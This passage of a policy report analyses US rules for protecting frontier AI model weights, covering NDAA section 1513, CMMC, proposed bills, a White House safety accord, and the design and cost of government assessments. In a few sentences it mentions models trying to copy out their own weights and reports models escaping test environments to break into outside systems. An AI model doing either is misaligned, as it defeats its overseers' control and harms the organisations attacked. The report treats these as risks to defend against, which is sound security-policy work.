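The department's leaders already favor speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the research group LawAI, cite a January strategy memo in which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". *The NDAA* urges Congress to ensure that the cost-benefit analysis takes serious account of risks such as tampering. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing process so it could adopt the most advanced models rapidly.

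Section 1513 does not require a third-party assessment. The Pentagon could comply by having developers assess themselves, sending DIBCAC to assess them, or requiring a certificate from a C3PAO. The law names CMMC as one of the programs to extend and requires the Pentagon to build the new framework into it only as far as feasible. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) describes the law more strictly, as directing the Pentagon to build the framework into CMMC.

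### What had appeared by December 2026

Section 1513 sets only one deadline, which required the Pentagon to update the congressional defense committees on its progress by June 16, 2026. The Pentagon sets its own timetable for the framework and the contract rule. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Binders won’t stop bullets* noted that the deadline had passed. The Pentagon may have briefed the committees privately, but as of early December it does not appear to have published the update, the framework or a proposed contract rule.

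CMMC's history suggests that a contract rule under section 1513 could take years. Congress ordered CMMC in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, and the CMMC contract rule took effect in November 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, the section 1513 rule would take effect in late 2031.

Some related provisions have firmer deadlines.

| Section of the 2025 act | What the Pentagon must produce | Deadline |
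|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for the AI it uses | June 16, 2026 |
| 1512 | A report on threats and security measures | August 31, 2026 |
| 1513 | A progress update | June 16, 2026 |
| 1513 | The framework and contract rule | None |
| 1533 | A standard way to assess the AI models it uses | June 1, 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessments of its major AI systems | January 1, 2028 |

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers security inside the department, so it would not make a developer protect its own servers. The assessments under section 1533 will include FedRAMP's security requirements, according to Basumallik and colleagues, but those requirements may not cover the systems where a developer trains its models. Section 6601 orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research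 Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon could use that guidance for its top tier.

The department has issued other rules for buying AI. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the department sent its acquisition leaders guidance on President Trump's directives about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. A security framework is harder to write, but the contrast suggests that the department's priorities also affect how quickly it issues rules.

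### Building on a suspended program

The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside certification requirement in July, before publishing any AI framework to build on it. If the AI framework extended CMMC as it now stands, most developers would assess their own protection of model weights.

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* advised companies to expect that CMMC would survive and be extended to AI. The program has survived, but its certification rule is suspended, so the AI framework has no working example of mandatory outside assessment to copy.

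The Pentagon justified the suspension by citing the cost to small businesses and the shortage of assessors, but these reasons apply poorly to AI developers. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the department reached agreements with only eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use advanced AI on its classified networks. DIBCAC could probably assess all eight every year if it hired people who understood AI systems. The suspension stops contracting officers from requiring a DIBCAC certificate under CMMC, but a new contract rule for AI could restore that requirement for these companies.

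The framework could also address the Pentagon's complaint that CMMC checks a firm only on a particular day, because Section 1513 calls for continuous monitoring and for an evaluation of commercial tools that provide it.

A stricter program might still meet political resistance. In June President Trump signed an order on AI and cyber defense that explicitly rejected a new licensing regime for AI development, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A company can develop AI without meeting a condition that applies only to defense contractors, so such a condition is not a license, but opponents could present it as a step toward licensing.

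### A developer with a contract and one without

Suppose a developer called Alder sells the Pentagon a model, Alder 4, which also runs Alder's public chatbot. Alder uses a stronger model, Alder 5, for its own research. Its rival, Birch, has equally capable models but does no business with the Pentagon. The table gives a likely reading of what the contract rule could make Alder protect.

| What Alder has | Covered? | Reason |
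|---|---|---|
| Alder 4's weights on servers for Pentagon users | Yes | The Pentagon acquired the model |
| The same weights on servers for the public chatbot | Probably | The definition covers the weights without limiting where they are |
| Backups, and copies on researchers' workstations | Probably | The same |
| Alder 4's source code, training data and methods | Yes | The definition names them |
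| The computers that trained Alder 4 | Probably | The definition includes components involved in development, but doesn't name hardware |
| Alder 5's weights | No | The Pentagon hasn't acquired Alder 5 |
| Methods that Alder used for both models | Yes | They helped produce Alder 4 |

Alder could dispute every "probably" in the table. It could argue that it developed Alder 4 with its own money before the Pentagon became a customer, that the contract covers only hosting, and that a narrowly tailored rule should therefore cover only the servers for Pentagon users. If the Pentagon agreed, the rule would do little to prevent theft, because a spy could copy identical weights from the chatbot's servers. The Pentagon could reply that security must match the danger of a theft, which is the same wherever the thief copies the weights.

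Alder might escape the rule altogether. CMMC exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. If the AI rule had the same exemption, Alder could claim that the Pentagon was buying its ordinary chatbot.

The exclusion of Alder 5 is harder to fix by interpretation. A developer may keep its best model inside the company for months. Section 1513 would protect such a model only indirectly, through the methods and equipment it shares with a model the Pentagon has acquired.

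Birch would have no duties under section 1513. If a cloud company hosted Birch's model for the Pentagon, the cloud company would have to protect the copies it held. Birch would have to protect its own copies only if the rule extended to suppliers, as Freshfields expects. Otherwise, its weights would be subject only to any disclosure laws and voluntary commitments that applied to Birch.

### Senator Gillibrand's reporting bill

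Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2, 2026. The bill mostly concerns how the military uses AI, but one section would require contractors that supply advanced models to report security incidents to the Pentagon.

A contractor would have 72 hours from discovery to report the theft of model weights, unauthorized access to them or credible evidence of an attempt, including an attempt by a model to copy out its own weights. Unlike the laws in California and New York, the bill doesn't require anyone to be hurt first. Contractors would have seven days to report other serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behavior. A flaw that could let someone steal weights seems to fit both deadlines, so the Pentagon would need to specify which one applies when it writes the guidance that the bill requires.

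The reporting duty would be broader than section 1513 because it covers incidents involving any model the contractor develops. Alder would have to report the theft of Alder 5 even though the Pentagon had never acquired it. The duty would also begin much sooner, since the Pentagon would have 90 days after enactment to add the clause to existing contracts.

S. 4656 does not add an outside assessment of weight security. It requires realistic testing before the military deploys AI for high-risk purposes, but those tests measure how a system performs, not whether a spy could steal its weights from the developer. The 72-hour period for reporting a theft starts only when the contractor discovers the theft, so a developer with poor monitoring could report fewer incidents than one that watched its systems closely. The Pentagon could then mistake the lack of reports for good security.

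In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a second bill, for contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent reports that these companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices and who had access to their weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. If they checked properly each time, they would find a change they had missed after 45 days on average, compared with six months under CMMC's yearly affirmation. But the companies would still be certifying their own information. The threshold also needs a clear definition, because the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI developers were each worth *up to* $200 million, and actual spending could be much lower.

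### The next authorization act

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA by mid-October 2026. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes working on NDAA provisions that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats.

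The Senate version would help small businesses and newcomers pay for CMMC Level 2 certification, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. This suggests the committee expects outside certification to continue in some form. The bill would also require security standards for AI agents and a central record of AI incidents. Draft text from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. As described, none of these measures would require an outside assessment of how well a developer secures its model weights.

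In the House, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed an amendment that would have the Pentagon write guidance for AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting spies (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under the amendment, following the guidance would be voluntary. Another amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon identify AI systems that would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them, possibly drawing on how the Energy Department handles nuclear secrets. That threat would be a better basis for deciding which systems to protect than whether the Pentagon had bought them.

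### A contract that a developer can refuse

ARI, which lobbied for section 1513, says the section "closes a dangerous gap" and gives companies a commercial reason to guard against model theft (*Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*). Crowell & Moring thinks the Pentagon's buying power could turn the Pentagon's requirements into a standard for the wider industry. This is most likely for safeguards that are hard to confine to one customer, such as vetting the engineers who work on a model. A developer could more easily limit other safeguards to a separate system for the government.

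Freshfields warns contractors that the AI rules will probably become a target for False Claims Act cases, but says companies that comply early could gain an advantage over their rivals. The risk of such cases makes procurement a stronger way to protect model weights, because False Claims Act penalties can be much heavier than SB 53's and whistleblowers can receive a share of the money recovered.

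These penalties apply only to companies that want government money. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) argued that "punitive strings" discourage companies from doing defense work and could drive some out. The letter was objecting to limits on share buybacks, not to AI security rules, but expensive security requirements could have the same effect.

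If an SL5 data center cost $20 billion, which is within Nevo's estimate, it would cost 100 times what a $200 million Pentagon contract pays. No developer would build one just to win such a contract. A developer could instead turn down the work, or sell the Pentagon an older model and keep its best one outside the rule. Strict requirements would therefore work better if the government helped pay for them.

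The Pentagon can also lose leverage over a developer for reasons unrelated to security. In early 2026 it clashed with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military use of its Claude models, and it left Anthropic out of the agreements it made in May. If the dispute leaves Anthropic without a defense contract, section 1513 will not require the company to protect its model weights, even though they would be just as useful to a foreign government that stole them.

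## Proposed certification regimes for AI developers

Section 1513 can protect weights only at developers that want Pentagon contracts. A regime for the whole industry would need another source of authority. Mitch and colleagues developed several options, drawing on their comparison of seven American security programs and on interviews with experts from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry.

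They concluded that a program needs four things to get firms to comply: a leading body with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that firms meet them; and a means of enforcement. More firms fell short where one of these was weak. By this test, California's SB 53 has penalties but no security requirements of its own and no routine verification. CMMC has requirements and penalties, but since July it has lost most of its outside verification. FedRAMP formally has all four, but it had little power to refuse Microsoft's GCC High.

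### Four models

Mitch and colleagues describe three possible compliance regimes and a fourth approach that relies on developers to regulate themselves. The table's payment entries are inferences from how similar programs work.

| Model | Who sets the standard | Who assesses | Who would probably pay | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by law | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | A repair plan, rising penalties, public disclosure, suspension of operations |
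| Authorization for federal use | GSA, through an extension of FedRAMP | A third-party assessor | The developer | A repair plan, then suspension or loss of the authorization |
| Industry certification | Committees of an industry consortium | A third-party assessor, whose work a committee reviews | Developers, through dues and fees | A repair plan, public disclosure, loss of the certificate |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer, guided by voluntary standards | The developer, with optional government tests | The developer, with taxpayers funding the help | Nothing formal |

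Alder sells a model to the Pentagon, and its rival Birch does not. Government-enforced standards would require both to register their high-risk models, assess themselves and submit quarterly risk reports. The institute would assign each developer a tier based on risk, review its security plan and conduct inspections. The law could also cover Alder 5, the model Alder keeps for its own research, if it defined "high-risk" by a model's capabilities rather than its users.

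Authorization for federal use would cover Alder but not Birch. Its requirements would depend on the sensitivity of the data and the impact of the system, as FedRAMP's do, so Alder could again argue that its research servers were out of scope. The program could instead set the tier by how much damage a theft would do, as section 1513 does.

An industry consortium could include both companies. Its members would know which safeguards are practical, and might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But a developer that disliked the rules could stay out, so the consortium would be tempted to keep them lenient.

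Under self-regulation, the government could still share intelligence about attackers and give developers access to its penetration testing and staff vetting. Developers can't easily buy equivalents, so this help would be worth offering under any of the four models.

Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to achieve the most security and impose the heaviest burden on industry, and self-regulation to achieve the least security and impose the lightest burden. These ratings are reasonable judgments rather than measurements, and the high rating for government enforcement assumes that the new institute could hire qualified staff. A law could combine the models, for example by having a consortium draft the standard and government inspectors enforce it.

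### What the White House accord's auditors will check

The federal government has so far chosen something close to self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

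- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

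The accord had no deadlines until December 3. Each company is now due to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). It is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and should aim to have the board committee meet by the same date.

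The accord does not expressly ask the auditors to check weight security. They are supposed to assess the controls in the first layer, which mostly concern what a model might do to the outside world. The list includes cybersecurity as a danger that models create but omits theft of the models themselves. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company's controls worked even if hundreds of employees could copy its weights.

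A company could still choose to include weight security. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be using other systems in an unintended way, and some safeguards against that would also stop a human thief. The year-end commitments include a roadmap for cybersecurity risks, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), and a company could interpret that roadmap as covering its own defenses. But Faisal also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets developers define the scope of their own oversight.

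The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the audits. Each company sets its own internal standards, so the auditors may apply six different tests. There is no deadline for finishing an audit and no clear penalty for missing one. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards, which may eventually make their audits comparable.

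Avani Desai, the head of Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to conduct an audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of an auditor that helped design the controls it later assesses. CMMC's three-year ban on assessing one's own consulting clients would rule this out. Stricter rules could bring Schellman more business, but the gaps are real. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work. These changes would make the audits more reliable but wouldn't extend them to the security of model weights.

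The board committee is the accord's most useful feature because independent directors have less reason than executives to play down a finding that could delay a launch. But the accord as described does not require the companies to show the findings to the government or the public, so the government might learn of a bad result only from a whistleblower, as it did with MORSECORP.

The six companies could fix the most important omission by including protection against theft of model weights in the standards due in January. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, so any pressure to do this will probably have to come from their boards, their customers or Congress.

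### Proposals in Congress and from auditors

According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced AI in a federal framework under civilian leadership, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" and not inside the national security apparatus.

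Choosing between a civilian agency and an intelligence agency is harder for weight security than for AI in general. A civilian agency is easier for Congress and the public to supervise, but the intelligence agencies know the most about how foreign spies break in. The Commerce Department could run the program and borrow testers from the National Security Agency. Commerce already has agreements, signed in May 2026, to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But testing a model's abilities requires different staff from testing the security of the building where its weights are stored.

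Secrecy is another point of dispute. In August the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Nolan reports that smaller developers complained, and critics feared that the government was quietly giving some companies a head start. A program for weight security could avoid much of this problem by publishing its requirements and keeping only the findings secret. CMMC and FedRAMP both publish their requirements.

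*The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, uses a different standard for adequate protection, under which a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If a regulator applied this standard to weight security, a very useful model could pass with weak defenses, even though it is the kind of model a foreign government would most like to steal. A better test would be whether further safeguards would prevent more harm than they cost.

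Private auditors are developing their own products. Desai welcomes a joint offering from the AICPA, an accountants' association, and AIUC, which has a certification for AI agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's safeguards with quarterly technical tests of its agents. But the technical tests examine how an agent behaves, so they would provide little evidence about who can copy the underlying model's weights.

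### Ten developers instead of 70,000 contractors

A shortage of assessors helped stop CMMC, but it need not stop a program for AI developers, because there are so few developers to assess. If a law covered ten companies, including the main developers that signed the accord, a government team might do the following work at each one every year. The numbers are assumptions chosen to allow a much deeper check than CMMC's.

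| Task | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the developer's automated evidence and quarterly reports | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Assess its safeguards on site | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Simulate an attack without warning | 12 | 10 | 120 |
| Recheck the repairs | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | | | **225** |

If each assessor works 45 weeks a year, assessing one developer takes five full-time people and assessing ten takes 50. Managers, lawyers, engineers and the team's own security staff might add 20 more. At $400,000 each in pay, benefits and taxes, the 70 staff would cost $28 million a year. Equipment, travel and secure offices might add 40 percent, bringing the total to about $39 million.

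The next table varies the two assumptions that matter most, the work per developer and the cost per employee.

| | Light program | Middle estimate | Heavy program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors per developer | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Total staff | 42 | 70 | 168 |
| Cost per employee | $300,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Total cost per year | $18 million | $39 million | $141 million |
| Cost per developer | $1.8 million | $3.9 million | $14.1 million |

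FedRAMP offers a rough check on these figures. In 2025 it had 28 staff and an $11 million budget, or about $393,000 per employee, including all other expenses. The middle estimate is $560,000 per employee on the same basis, which leaves room for higher salaries and better equipment.

Certifying 70,000 defense contractors would take more than 2,300 assessors, or one for every 30 firms. An AI program with five assessors for each of ten developers would need only 50 assessors and could put about 150 times as much effort into each firm. Even the heavy program would cost less than twice as much as training GPT-4. If the government charged developers for it through a common fund, no developer could choose or pay its own assessor.

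The number of sites could matter more than the number of developers. If each developer kept its weights at 20 sites, and four people spent a week at each site, the team would need about 18 more assessors. Developers that rent space from the same cloud company could share some of these visits. A lower legal threshold that brought in 30 developers would roughly triple the program's cost.

A government team would also survive a pause better than private assessors, since it would not need to win customers. But it would depend on Congress for money unless the law guaranteed its fees, and FedRAMP's budget halved in one year.

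### How to test the locks without holding the weights

Letting outsiders examine a developer's defenses creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven security risks of giving evaluators access, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The study, published by the British defense research institute RUSI with support from Google, covers only private evaluators who test models, but most of the risks would also apply to government assessors.

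Two of the seven, reconstructing a model's capabilities and bypassing its safety rules, mainly involve using the model itself, which a security assessor would rarely need to do. The table adapts the other five to an assessment of weight security.

| Risk | How an assessor could cause it | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A tester reaches the real weights and copies them | Use a decoy file |
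| Model manipulation | A test accidentally changes the weights or code | Let the assessor read settings but not change them |
| Accidental exposure | A report on the developer's weaknesses leaks | Keep the evidence on the developer's premises |
| Stolen credentials | A spy gets hold of an assessor's login | Issue logins that expire within hours |
| Lingering access | The assessor's account still works after the visit | Have a second person confirm its removal |

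Hurel and colleagues base their precautions on familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, limiting how long they have it, and assuming a break-in will happen. They divide responsibility for the precautions between developers and evaluators.

The most dangerous test would be much safer if testers tried to steal a decoy instead of real model weights. The developer would fill a file with two terabytes of random numbers and store it exactly as it stores real weights. If the testers got the file out, they would have demonstrated the weakness without obtaining anything valuable. A dishonest developer might guard the decoy better than the real weights, so the assessor should choose which server holds it and compare that server's settings with those of the others. Testers who came across real weights should have to stop and prove what they had reached without copying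 it, for example by recording the file's name and size.

An assessor may not need an account for routine checks. The developer's engineer could enter the commands while the assessor chose what to request and watched the results. The program could then keep only hashes of the evidence, as CMMC does.

Developers should not use these precautions to keep assessors from what they need to examine. Hurel and colleagues describe developers restricting access for security reasons, which leaves evaluators without the information to do their work properly. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will lead to meaningful oversight. A certification program should let the assessor decide, within government rules, what an adequate check requires.

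### Vetting the assessors

Even assessors without access to the model weights learn where a developer's security is weak. The added risk depends on how many people already know. If 500 employees know the defenses well enough to help a thief, 12 outside testers increase that number by about 2 percent. If the developer has cut the number to 20 to reach the highest security level, the same testers increase it by 60 percent. The case for a small, permanent and carefully vetted assessment team therefore gets stronger as developers limit how many employees know their defenses.

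A single team that assesses every developer would also have a list of all their weaknesses. Suppose each person who can read the whole list has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of leaking it, through bribery, hacking or carelessness. The yearly chance of a leak would be about 7 percent if all 70 staff could read it, and 1 percent if only ten could. The team should therefore keep each developer's file separate, even though this would make it harder to notice weaknesses that several developers share.

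The assessors should go through at least the vetting that the developer requires of staff with similar knowledge, such as the interviews and regular rescreening in the draft SL5 standard. They would also need a waiting period before working for a rival developer, because they would learn the developer's valuable techniques as well as its weaknesses. The team's own computers would have to be as secure as the systems it assessed, a principle CMMC already applies to C3PAOs. Because background investigations are slow, a program would need to start hiring well before its first assessments.

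### The scarcity of skilled attackers

Assessors who simulate attacks would be the hardest to hire. In the middle estimate, about 27 of the 50 assessors would do this work. They would need some of the skills of a foreign intelligence service, and AI developers, security companies and intelligence agencies all want the same people. The other 23 could have more common skills, such as checking inventories and vetting records. Desai similarly distinguishes technical evaluators from assurance professionals, and argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

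If the government could find only nine such attackers, each simulated attack would take about 13 weeks. They could carry out three or four a year, so each developer would face one roughly every three years, the same interval as a CMMC assessment. Borrowing staff from the intelligence agencies for a year or two at a time would help, and the staff would return with an understanding of AI developers' systems.

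AI may also make up for some of the shortage. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Testers could use such models to try many more attack routes than they could by hand. Foreign intelligence services can do the same, so defenses would also have to withstand more attempts. A model should not attack the servers that hold its own weights unless a decoy has replaced them.

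A certificate should state how strong an attack the testers attempted. A team of twelve working for ten weeks would cost about $1.1 million in staff time, close to the €1 million budget that the European Code of Practice describes for outside attackers. The team could therefore test directly whether a developer meets the Code's minimum goal for defending against such attackers, but it could not imitate the far larger operation that the SL5 standard describes.
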